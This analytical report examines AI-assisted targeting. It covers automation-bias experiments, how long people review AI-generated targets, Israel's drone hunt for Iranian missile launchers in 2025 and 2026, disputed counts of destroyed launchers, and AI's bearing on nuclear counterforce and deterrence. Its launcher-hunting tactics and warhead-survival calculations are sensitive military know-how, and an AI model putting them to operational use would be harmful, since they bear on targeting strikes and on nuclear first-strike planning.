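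To measure these tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and had to identify it as their own side's or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation, labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In about a tenth of the rounds, participants got no recommendation.

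Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge being overconfident in AI, while those who know more understand its limits. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and less than 2 points more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested.

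These figures measure how much people relied on advice, and a switch could be right or wrong. Participants had been correct in only 53% of their practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen to advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's changed to match it. These estimates are more useful for a launcher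 hunt because they show how often a wrong label changes someone's mind.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' advantage may come from their training but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52%, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Cadets aren't experienced targeting officers either. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. That response is sensible, but in the field it helps only if the testing resembles the conditions of use.

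Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% is probably too high, because it probably includes many rounds in which participants already agreed with the algorithm. Those rounds would count as rejections, since participants are counted as following the advice only if they switched to it. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost as many as the roughly 519 easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

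Research on other kinds of work suggests that motivation affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, although its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, among experts doing work that resembled their real jobs. Military analysts may therefore be less prone to it, because they know the vehicles and understand the consequences of a mistake. But an analyst hunting launchers may have only a few minutes for each case.

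Improving the software can make people check less carefully. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst may examine a false alert less closely at a tunnel mouth where nine in ten alerts are correct than on a highway where most are false.

On the highway, however, even a small bias is harmful because there are so many false alerts. If analysts wrongly accepted 8.3% of the 50 daily false alerts in the earlier example, about 4 would get through, and at 18.2% about 9 would. Even if the analysts also accepted all 4.5 launchers that the detector flagged, 48% of the alerts they approved would be false at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. These figures are only illustrative, because rates from a survey about aircraft may not apply to launchers.

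Participants in the experiments always saw the aircraft before any advice arrived, so the researchers couldn't measure what happens when software fails to raise an alert, as it does when it misses a launcher.

### Reports of very short reviews in Gaza

The best-known allegation of superficial checking concerns Lavender, a program that Israel's military used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that it generated potential targets and that human operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

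On that reading, commanders decide beforehand how much doubt they will tolerate, and that decision may matter more than the time spent on each name. Israel's general position, according to the official in CTech's article, is that AI supports human decisions and doesn't replace them. That general position doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a particular name in Gaza.

A person can check some targets in a few seconds. In the University of Missouri's search for air-defence sites, which have a distinctive layout, reviewers averaged about 1.2 seconds per candidate and still rejected nearly all the false ones. A missile standing upright on a truck may be nearly as easy to recognise as these sites.

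Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture, so checking it takes much longer. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the problem with an openly fictional case. A program gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes social media posts that software has translated from a dialect the analyst doesn't speak. The analyst runs out of time and confirms the score without reviewing the rest. The story isn't evidence of what any military does, but it shows that a real review would require the original messages, a translator, and enough time to question how the program produced the score.

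When a launcher is disguised as a lorry carrying a closed container, an analyst may learn nothing more by studying the same picture for longer. The analyst needs to search older footage to find out where the lorry came from and whether it stopped at a known missile site.

### One target every 2.9 minutes

The pace of American strikes on Iran has raised similar doubts. Singh reports the Pentagon's figure of more than 2,000 targets in four days, or 96 hours:

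(96 × 60) / 2,000 = 2.88 minutes per target

This is the average interval between targets struck, not the time people spent reviewing each one, partly because they could prepare many targets before the war. If 1,500 of the 2,000 were fixed sites on existing lists, the other 500 would have been struck 11.5 minutes apart on average. But time on a list doesn't guarantee a careful check. A former senior US defence official quoted by Singh said the school in Minab may have been on target lists for years.

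Reviewers can also work in parallel. The number of reviews in progress at any moment is:

reviews in progress = time per review / interval between targets

If every target got a two-hour review, about 42 reviews would be under way at once (120 minutes / 2.88 minutes per target). A large headquarters with several shifts could manage that. A small team of 20 people, split into two 12-hour shifts, would have ten on duty at a time and could give each target about 29 minutes of one person's attention.

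The strike count also leaves out the candidates that people rejected. If that small team examined ten candidates for every one it struck, the 29 minutes would fall to 2.9 minutes per candidate. If 20 people shared the 1,000 targeting decisions the Army hopes to make each hour, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Experts cited by Singh warn that AI may produce more possible targets than people can properly verify.

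Review time can also shrink when one person has to approve every strike. A single commander approving all 2,000 strikes would have less than three minutes for each, even without sleeping. Five commanders sharing the work around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. To judge the quality of review from the pace of strikes, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how many targets they rejected and who had to approve the rest. Singh's article gives none of this information.

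For a mobile launcher, the average pace matters less than the few minutes before it fires or drives off.

### How software can give people more time

People are poor at watching for rare events. Ynet gives the example of a drone that flies for ten hours and records a concealed launcher for one minute, which an operator could easily miss. Soldiers used to watch such video for hours. Hoffmann, the missile researcher, says image recognition may help American and Israeli forces find launchers in it.

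An earlier alert can also leave more time for checking. Suppose a launcher stands on its pad for ten minutes before firing and a weapon needs three minutes to reach it. If an analyst watching several screens notices the launcher after five minutes, two minutes remain for checking and approval. Software that flags it after 30 seconds would leave six and a half minutes, which the analyst could use to compare a radar image, look for people nearby and trace where the truck came from.

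Commanders may prefer to use the extra minutes from a faster alert to strike sooner. They have a strong reason to, because the launcher's crew might fire early and the missile could kill people. The faster alert therefore improves checking of the target only if commanders set aside some of the extra time for it.

In the highway example, the detector raises about 55 alerts a day. At two minutes each, one analyst could check them all in less than two hours. But if ten arrive together, the analyst needs 20 minutes to get through them, and a launcher near the end of the queue may fire before anyone checks the alert. Headquarters would have to have enough analysts on duty for those peaks.

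## The hunt for Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel has hunted Iran's launchers with armed drones in two campaigns. The first lasted 12 days in June 2025. The second, fought alongside the United States, lasted nearly 40 days from 28 February 2026. Iranian missile fire fell sharply in both, and Israel claimed each time to have put about half or more of the launchers out of action. American intelligence later judged the second campaign much less effective than Israel had claimed.

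### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel opened Operation Rising Lion at about 3 a.m. on 13 June 2025. Some 200 fighter jets hit more than 100 targets in the first attacks, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a chronology compiled from open sources. The attacks killed the commander of the force that runs Iran's missiles, along with the heads of its missile, drone and air-defence commands. On the second day, an Israeli military spokesman said drones were over Tehran around the clock, gathering intelligence and assisting strikes.

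Such long-range drone missions were new. In *Israel's drone force goes deep into Iran after years in the shadows*, Ganot (2026) interviewed Colonel K., who had just retired as head of the Israeli air force's drone branch. She said her force built the capability within a few months and did not have it until the evening the operation began. Before the war, its drones had worked mostly along Israel's borders.

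From 14 June, jets and drones attacked launchers in western and north-western Iran almost every day. They also attacked the people and equipment supporting the launchers. On 19 June they struck trucks carrying missiles, digging equipment that Iran was using to restore launch sites, and nearby soldiers. On 22 June an Israeli aircraft killed soldiers who were loading launchers. FPRI notes that the drones stayed over the area constantly and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire.

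Drones attacked about 500 targets in the 12-day war, according to *We brought Gaza to Iran*, an account by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist that relies largely on defence officials. An Elbit executive told a drone industry conference that drones flew about 70% of Israel's flight hours and that the Hermes 900 helped to find dozens of hidden launchers, according to Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025).

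Crewed jets did most of the bombing. They flew 1,495 strike sorties and dropped 3,709 bombs on 2,879 targets, according to JINSA's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. If the drones' 500 targets are separate from these and both counts used the same method, drones flew 70% of the flight hours but hit 15% of the targets (500 of 3,379). That is plausible for drones, which spend most of a flight watching. The 500 also included air defences and radars, so fewer than 500 were launchers.

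The claim that the drone "helped to find" dozens of hidden launchers is even vaguer. It could mean that the drone's software flagged a launcher nobody knew about, or that a crew flew the drone to a place named by intelligence staff and confirmed what was there. By 18 June Israel said it had destroyed around half of Iran's launchers. If Iran had several hundred, the dozens found in hiding would account for only some of those destroyed, even if Israel hit every one.

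Iran fired about 550 missiles at Israel during the campaign. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025), citing an Israeli military correspondent, reports that the barrages shrank from roughly 40 missiles to a handful within the first week. The missile researcher Hoffmann writes in Missile Matters that Iran could still fire 40 to 50 at once several days into the war, so the decline may have been less steady. The Israeli military attributed the smaller barrages to Iran's trouble coordinating large attacks and said Iran wasn't saving missiles. An Israeli security source told Calcalist that the noise of the drones alone also deterred crews from preparing launches.

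### Drones at the exits, jets on the tunnels

After June 2025, Iran kept building missiles and spread its launchers over many sites. When the war resumed on 28 February 2026, Israel attacked across the whole country, no longer just in the west and north. The fullest account of this hunt is JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers*, which is based on interviews with a drone operator and a jet navigator in late March.

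The air force divided the work between drones and jets. Drones can stay overhead for many hours but carry light weapons, so they patrolled known launch sites and attacked any launcher that came out. The operator, Major A., said the first aim was to keep crews from leaving their tunnels. Jets carry heavy bombs but can stay only a short time, so they struck missile factories, headquarters and fuel depots, and bombed tunnel entrances to trap the launchers inside.

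Iran reopened blocked tunnels or dug new exits, so the jets had to keep returning. "You block and they open," the operator said. Israeli aircraft also bombed the machines that came to clear the rubble. The air force says it carried out nearly 5,000 strikes on Iran's missile programme in the first 24 days and hit more than 700 targets, or about seven strikes per target. That ratio is consistent with repeated attacks on the same sites.

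Intelligence staff chose where to look. They assumed that a site that had not fired for several days was blocked, and they put sites that had fired three days running at the top of the list. They drew up new strike plans every day, and the head of the air force, Major General Tomer Bar, approved them personally. JNS doesn't report who approved attacks on launchers that had only just driven out. Fox News' *Inside the Israeli drone unit taking on Iran and Hezbollah* reports that a commander, a pilot and an operator run each drone in one of the squadrons involved.

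### One crew's first mission

On Major A.'s first mission, his Hermes drone was already flying towards Iran when the war began. Three hours later it reached a launch site in central Iran, surrounded by air-defence batteries. The crew saw two missiles rise towards Israel on the way, and two more upright on their launchers at the site.

Another drone attacked first and missed. A.'s crew then fired, hit the target and saw further explosions on the ground. A report came in that another launcher was preparing to fire. The other drone missed again, and A.'s drone also missed. A.'s crew worked out what had gone wrong, made another pass and hit the launcher.

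Three of the five attacks therefore missed launchers that the crews could clearly see, so better recognition software would not have prevented any of the misses. A. blamed the conditions, saying that both the aircraft and its weapons were at the limits of their performance. One mission is far too small a sample to establish a hit rate, but if every shot had the same 40% chance of hitting, two shots would destroy a launcher only 64% of the time and three shots 78%.

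The account also suggests that the time available to strike a launcher can be longer than usually described. A. said that an upright missile can launch within seconds, but the last launcher stood there through two misses and a discussion of what to do next. Its crew may have been waiting for an order or dealing with a fault, or may have fled when the first bomb landed.

A. was also told where to look. He saw the first launchers himself at a site he had orders to watch, and somebody reported the other one to him. "To hit launchers, you need a very serious back office," he told JNS. A branch of air force intelligence located the launch sites, confirmed targets and directed aircraft in flight. Another drone operator, interviewed separately by JNS, confirmed that hunting launchers was a main task. According to the article, the drones spent much of their time gathering intelligence to find targets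 before a strike.

### The counts of destroyed launchers

The early counts are Israeli claims or are based on them. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) relays a count from Bloomberg. JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026) is an estimate by an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel.

Most of the later figures come from unnamed American officials describing intelligence assessments. Kurdistan24's *CNN* relays them from CNN, Iran International's *Iran retains significant military capability* (2026) from CBS, and Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) from the New York Times. FDD, which published *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), is a Washington institute that argues for further strikes.

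| Date in 2026 | Launchers | Whose figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Over 300 destroyed | Israeli air force | Missile Matters |
| 5 March | 75% of 400 lost | Institute's estimate | JINSA |
| 12 March | About two-thirds destroyed | Israeli military | The Express Tribune |
| 23 March | About 335, or 70%, "taken out of use" | Israeli air force | JNS |
| Early April | About half intact, some of them buried | US intelligence | Kurdistan24 |
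| 8 April (ceasefire) | About half of launch systems intact | US officials | Iran International |
| Early May | About 70% of mobile launchers still fielded | US intelligence | Khaleej Times |
| 26 May | About half lost | Institute's estimate | FDD |

Israeli claims passed 300 launchers in the first five days, a rate of over 60 a day, but reached only 335 by 23 March, which is fewer than two a day over the next 19 days. JINSA had forecast that only 70 launchers would be left by 7 March, but on 12 March Israeli officials still estimated that about a third of the launchers survived, a share that had barely changed in a week.

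The simplest explanation is that strikes destroyed the launchers in the open or at known sites first, while the rest stayed underground. Another is that the first claims were too high, and later strikes only brought the actual total up to the number already claimed. Pilots' early reports have been badly wrong before, as in Iraq in 1991.

US defense officials denied the American figures. A Pentagon spokesman called the CNN report "completely wrong". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators on 14 May that reports like the one in The New York Times were "not accurate", but he gave no figure of his own. Nobody outside the two governments can check either side's count against a list of wrecked launchers.

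Figures from later in the year are for missiles. In November 2026 US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said confidence in such estimates can be extremely low even with all the classified information. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, reports an estimate that Iran makes up to 50 missiles a month, about half its pre-war rate. On 10 November Iran released video of missiles and launchers in what it called a new underground "missile city", though the site may not be new.

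If half of a pre-war force of 470 launchers survived, Iran would have roughly 6 to 11 missiles for each one. The shortage of launchers would then limit it to firing a small part of its stock at one time, however many missiles it built.

### Why the counts differ by a hundred launchers

The Israeli military estimated that Iran began the war with about 470 launchers. Subtracting 335 leaves 135. If half survived, as American intelligence believed about ten days later, 235 were left, which is 100 more.

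Buried launchers could account for nearly all of the difference between the Israeli and American counts. The Israeli phrase "taken out of use" covers launchers trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance, whereas the Americans counted some buried launchers as intact. An Israeli breakdown of 280 launchers listed about 200 as destroyed and 80 as unusable because jets had hit the tunnels that held them. If the same proportion held for the 335, about 96 were trapped and 239 destroyed. Counting the trapped launchers as survivors gives 231 survivors, or 49% of the force.

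That match depends on a proportion that may have changed between the two counts. The figure of 200 is also uncertain. Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran’s Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports* says the Israeli military counted them from June 2025, so the total would include launchers from both campaigns. And 200 destroyed is hard to reconcile with the air force's earlier claim of more than 300, unless that claim also included trapped launchers.

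The May assessment is harder to explain, because 70% of 470 is 329 launchers, 94 more than in early April. According to Khaleej Times, Iran had by then regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites, and to 30 of its 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. But reopening tunnels would not raise the American count if the April figure already included the buried launchers. In that case, either Iran would have had to repair or build 94 launchers in about a month, or the analysts changed what they were counting.

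The Israeli and American estimates may differ because they start from different totals. FDD points out that Israeli estimates of Iran's missiles tend to cover only those that can reach Israel, leaving out the shorter-range ones aimed at Gulf states and American bases. If Israel counted launchers the same way, the American total would be larger. American analysts have not published their starting total, but if it was about 670, the 200 launchers Israel counts as destroyed outright would be 30% of it, and the American figure of 70% remaining would also be right. JINSA started from 400, and on that basis a loss of 335 would be 84%.

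Repairs make it harder to distinguish destroyed launchers from damaged ones. The jet navigator told JNS that Israel attacked people who returned to tend to damaged launchers, which shows that Iran was trying to save some of them. A truck with a wrecked hydraulic arm may return to service in weeks, unlike one whose missile exploded on top of it.

Counting decoys as launchers would also overstate Iran's losses. If 50 of the 335 were dummies, Iran lost 285 real launchers and kept 185. Neither air force has said how many decoys it hit. In June 2025 Israel bombed two F-14 fighters at a Tehran airport that FPRI describes as either unserviceable or dummies, so a strike can look successful on video without destroying a working weapon. The American and Israeli militaries have released dozens of strike videos, but these seldom show what was inside the vehicles.

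All four explanations imply that Iran's real losses were lower or only temporary. The evidence best fits an estimate that, while the bombing lasted, Iran lost the use of 50% to 70% of the launchers that could reach Israel, and that it permanently lost fewer.

### Why Iran fired fewer missiles

Iran's launch rate fell faster than its number of launchers. The United Arab Emirates, which has been unusually open with its figures, reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days of the 2026 war, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days. The daily average fell 90%, from about 82 to 8.

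Hoffmann wrote on 4 March that the loss of launchers was very likely the cause of the fall in missile fire. It was probably a large part of the cause. But if firing had fallen only in proportion to the number of launchers, a 90% fall would have required a 90% loss of launchers, and even the highest claims that week were closer to 75%. If half of the launchers survived and together fired a tenth as many missiles as before, each fired on average a fifth as often.

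Some of the drop reflects the high starting point. Crews may have had missiles loaded and orders ready for the opening barrage, and no force could keep up that pace. The Emirates were also only one of several targets, but the trend over Israel was similar. From 28 February to 24 March, Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel in 339 waves, or about 1.5 per wave. That was about 20 missiles a day, compared with 46 a day in June 2025.

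A crew with a working launcher may not fire because a drone is circling over the tunnel exit, rubble blocks the tunnel, or no order arrives. Hoffmann thinks damage to Iran's command left small units acting on plans approved in advance, sometimes on their own initiative. That would explain why the waves became so small and, less directly, why the total fell. In Ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses*, an Israeli military source said Iran still had many launchers in its tunnels but struggled to bring them out.

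Iran may also have chosen to fire less. FDD reports that towards the end of the war it conserved its missiles and relied more on drones, especially against the Gulf states. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes an "operational pivot". In comments quoted by DW, she wrote that Iran fired more than 500 missiles and 2,000 drones in the opening days, and fewer than 5% hit. Launches then fell by over 90% in two weeks, while the share that hit began to rise.

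A rising hit rate fits a deliberate change of tactics, but it could also have come from defenders running short of interceptors or Iran firing its older missiles first. If Iran was saving missiles for a longer war, the hunt for launchers explains less of the drop in firing on quiet days. The hunt would explain more of it if Iran was saving missiles because it could no longer fire salvos large enough to overwhelm defences.

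The remaining launchers were still dangerous. Hoffmann estimated that Iran had fired 600 to 700 missiles by 4 March. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of more than 2,200 fired by November, which would mean Iran fired at least 1,500 after Israel claimed to have destroyed 300 launchers. FDD counts fewer, with 2,200 to 2,400 across four Iranian operations since 2024. Subtracting the missiles fired in June 2025 leaves fewer than 1,900 for the other three.

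### How Iran adapted

Iranian crews became harder to catch between the two wars. Major A. said their launch times had grown shorter, though he gave no figures. Dispersal forced Israel to watch many more exits. JNS reports that Iran disguised some launchers as civilian lorries.

Iran also set traps for drones by placing surface-to-air missiles beside many of its launch sites. An aircraft that came close enough to hit a launcher also came within range of the missiles. A security official told Ynet that the missiles were meant to threaten the aircraft that prevented launches.

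Iran protected its launchers best by keeping them in tunnels. Bombing a tunnel entrance traps the launcher inside but also shields it from further bombs, and Iran can dig it out once the aircraft leave. World Israel News reported that satellite pictures taken later in 2026 showed Iran had dug out some of the blocked entrances.

### Drone losses and control of the air

The drones used in the hunt are large and slow, and they can circle over a tunnel for hours only if few weapons can shoot at them. Israel lost drones in June 2025 but no crewed aircraft. Calcalist doesn't give the number of drones lost, but reports that the defence ministry wanted money to replace them. Israeli officials told Ynet that Iran shot down several more in 2026. The United States lost up to 11 drones, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by FPRI, including at least one that an Iranian missile destroyed in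 its hangar in Jordan.

Israel accepted these losses because the drones carried no crew. Major A. expected to lose aircraft on the first day and called it a calculated risk. Commanders could therefore use drones near defences where they would hesitate to have a crewed jet circle, which partly explains how the drones reached central Iran within hours of the opening attack. According to Ynet, regular patrols over wide areas began only after Israel had gained control of the air.

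Jets, drones and electronic warfare all contributed to that control. FPRI examined more than 35 American strike videos and found that drones had helped to destroy at least three radars, two anti-drone jamming systems and some air-defence launchers. Ben Kimon (2026), in *The electronic warfare personnel who 'opened' the skies of Iran*, credits Israel's Air Defense Command with letting the air force fly freely in both campaigns and again in June 2026. Control was never complete, however, and by mid-March the attackers had reportedly destroyed 80% of Iran's air defences but still struggled to find the 358, a small surface-to-air missile that Iran fires from a simple rail.

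The hunt required control of the air, but that alone can't explain its results. The coalition controlled the air over Iraq in 1991 and could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Israel and the United States added aircraft that stayed over the exits day and night, each carrying both sensors and weapons, and had far better knowledge of where the exits were.

### How much credit the recognition software deserves

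There is no published count of the launchers that software found before a person or another sensor did. The closest claims concern two Elbit products. One of the company's executives said, without mentioning software, that the Hermes 900 helped to find dozens of launchers in 2025. Ynet reported during the 2026 war that the drone's wide-area camera system detects launch preparations automatically, but the report gave no results from Iran.

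The known parts of the hunt would work without automatic recognition. To bomb a tunnel entrance, a jet needs its coordinates. Such strikes account for more than a quarter of the launchers put out of use, according to the Israeli breakdown. A drone crew watching a tunnel exit can see a truck drive out, and a person can recognise a missile on a screen once it stands upright on its launcher. After a launch, sensors that detect the heat or track the missile's path show where to look.

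Hoffmann attributes the successful strikes to prewar intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes, and to constant surveillance by a presumably large number of drones. He doesn't list recognition software. Neither do the two drone operators, although serving officers have good reason not to describe classified tools, and a crew may not know that software selected the video it received.

The software would have been most useful for video that nobody had time to watch, where an early alert could leave more time for a strike. It could also search old recordings for places where launchers had stopped, which would improve the intelligence for later strikes. Both uses are plausible, but their effects would be hard to see in a count of destroyed launchers.

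Comparing the two campaigns doesn't isolate the software's effect, because by 2026 Israel had more experience over Iran, the United States was also bombing, the attacks covered the whole country and Iran had changed its methods. The slow pace after 4 March doesn't show how well the software worked either, because many of the remaining launchers were underground, where it couldn't detect them.

Measuring the detection software's contribution would require a record of what first drew attention to each launcher: an old list of sites, an intercepted message, the heat of a launch, a person watching a screen, or an alert from a detector. The record would also have to include launchers that drove past a camera and fired without triggering an alert. The Israeli air force may well hold much of this information, since it reviews its missions. Until it publishes some of it, prior intelligence, constant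 presence and control of the air explain most of the known results, and the software's contribution could be anything from a small saving of labour to a real but secondary cause.

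## When the launchers may carry nuclear weapons

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a launcher that escaped the drones could fire only a conventional missile, but Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks. If an enemy can't find and destroy those trucks, their owner can still fire back after an attack. Governments expect the threat of retaliation to deter a first strike.

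*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to protect nuclear weapons. A state can harden them in silos and bunkers, hide them, or build so many that some survive. More accurate missiles have made hardening much less useful. By the brief's estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. Two of the 2017 warheads would have a 99% chance if their failures were unrelated.

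A truck-mounted launcher can't withstand a nearby explosion, but an attacker has to know where it is. The RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gives this as the reason most nuclear powers favour mobile launchers. North Korea had a further reason, because when it acquired nuclear weapons it already had a large force of truck-mounted missiles but only an obsolescent air force and navy, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026).

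### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive. The chance that none survives is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

An attacker would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of destroying all 100, because 0.993^100 is about 0.5. Smaller forces are much easier to eliminate.

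| Launchers | Chance that none survives, at 95% each | Chance needed against each for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 8% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 99.7% |

Lieber and Press think that further nuclear cuts could make a first strike more tempting. A treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets, while the conventional weapons and sensors that could be used against them keep improving.

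The 95% combines the chance of finding a launcher with the chance of hitting it. If sensors locate 97% of the launchers and weapons destroy 98% of those, the total is about 95%. Firing a second weapon at each located launcher would bring the hit rate close to 100%, but the total could never exceed 97%, because nobody can aim at launchers the sensors missed. Even with perfect weapons, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 5%, so the debate about mobile launchers is mainly about sensors.

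The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a real attack. Suppose the attacker thinks it has broken the code in which launcher crews report their positions. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case it destroys all 100 launchers, and a 10% chance that the reports are a deception, in which case it destroys only 50. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives has risen from 0.6% to 90%.

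The chance of a disastrous failure has risen too. In one case out of ten, 50 launchers survive, which would almost never happen if each launcher's survival were independent of the others'. Bad weather or jammed satellite navigation could also spoil many attacks at once. The defender can reduce the damage from a single intelligence success by giving its units different codes, bases and routines. Neither side can be certain beforehand which case it is in.

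### The argument that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In their policy brief, they write that since the failed Scud hunt of 1991, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. It can now collect many kinds of signals continuously, and can process them and pass them to commanders much faster. They accept that finding mobile launchers is still a major challenge.

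Geist and Lohn describe an American research project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which aimed to use the artificial intelligence of the time against Soviet mobile launchers. It would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks by crewed B-2 bombers.

In a letter the American Physical Society published in April 2018, critics wrote that they were not convinced a critical shift had happened. They accepted that missiles had become more accurate, but pointed out that this matters mostly for attacking silos, and that only Russia and the United States kept a significant share of their nuclear weapons in silos. China has since built many silos. Better accuracy does little against a truck whose location is unknown, so for mobile launchers the case for such a shift depends on sensing.

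Specialists at workshops that RAND held in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mainly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent researcher on neural networks that generate fake images, thought that states would be able to prevent this by deceiving the software. Geist and Lohn add that even a tracking system that doesn't work could be dangerous, because a government that believes an enemy can find its launchers may build more weapons or plan to fire sooner.

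A successful campaign elsewhere can encourage that belief. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls an event an "exemplar" when it changes what people consider feasible, even if it succeeded only on a small scale. Israel's hunt for Iranian launchers may well become one. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after the June 2025 campaign, describes it as closer to an attack on strategic forces than the Scud hunt was. Israel had far more at stake than the pilots of 1991 and had spent years preparing its intelligence.

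CSIS applies the question to China with a model that Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. The model simulates an American nuclear strike on China's mobile launchers, either in their peacetime garrisons or dispersed to underground sites in a crisis. Few launchers in the garrisons survive. If American surveillance keeps improving and Chinese warheads are as unreliable as Beijing is thought to assume, at most 22 launchers on high alert would survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

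Thirty warheads could still devastate American cities. CSIS notes that supporters of missile defence hope to stop an attack of that size, but a small chance of missing each warhead adds up over 30 of them. If defences had a 90% chance of stopping each warhead, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4%. An even chance of stopping them all would require a success rate of almost 98% against each.

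*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 essay from AI Frontiers, forecasts that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. A strike on 100 nuclear launchers would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each one to have even odds of destroying them all, and it would have to succeed before the surviving crews could fire. The campaigns over Iran fell far short of that rate. After more than three weeks, the Israeli air force claimed to have put 70% of the launchers out of use. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a 2026 blog post by the pseudonymous Secretary of Defense Rock, cites a Washington Post report that the CIA estimated Iran had kept about 75% of its mobile launchers.

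### Why Iran was an easier case

The Irish Times reported that the drones could wait over Iran's tunnels because Iran's air defences had failed. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on the control of the air it would need to do the same in a war with China. China could shoot at the drones. Cruise missiles might replace them, but the missiles would be needed elsewhere and would lack the range to reach silos deep inland.

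The size of the country also matters. Lieber and Press calculated how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover, and found the country's launchers very exposed. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points to a footnote in which they concede that the result can't be directly applied to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres and China about 9.6 million. If each drone covered 80 square kilometres, the area Elbit claims for its wide-area camera, watching all of North Korea would take 1,500 drones in the air at once, and watching all of China would take 120,000. Launchers keep mostly to roads, so the real numbers would be smaller, but China would still take far more drones to watch than North Korea.

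A launcher can also move while a weapon is on its way. In RAND's model, if the missiles take ten minutes to arrive, even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying it. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads, or 900 to 1,500 if the defender added 200 decoys that the sensors couldn't distinguish from launchers. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, and concludes that a strike on China would use up too many warheads.

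Far fewer weapons are needed when they start close to the launcher. RAND's model requires only one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, and conventional weapons become practical when the flight takes just a few minutes. An armed drone over a tunnel exit is close enough to strike within that time. But the drone has to survive there, so most of the advantage disappears if the defender's air defences still work.

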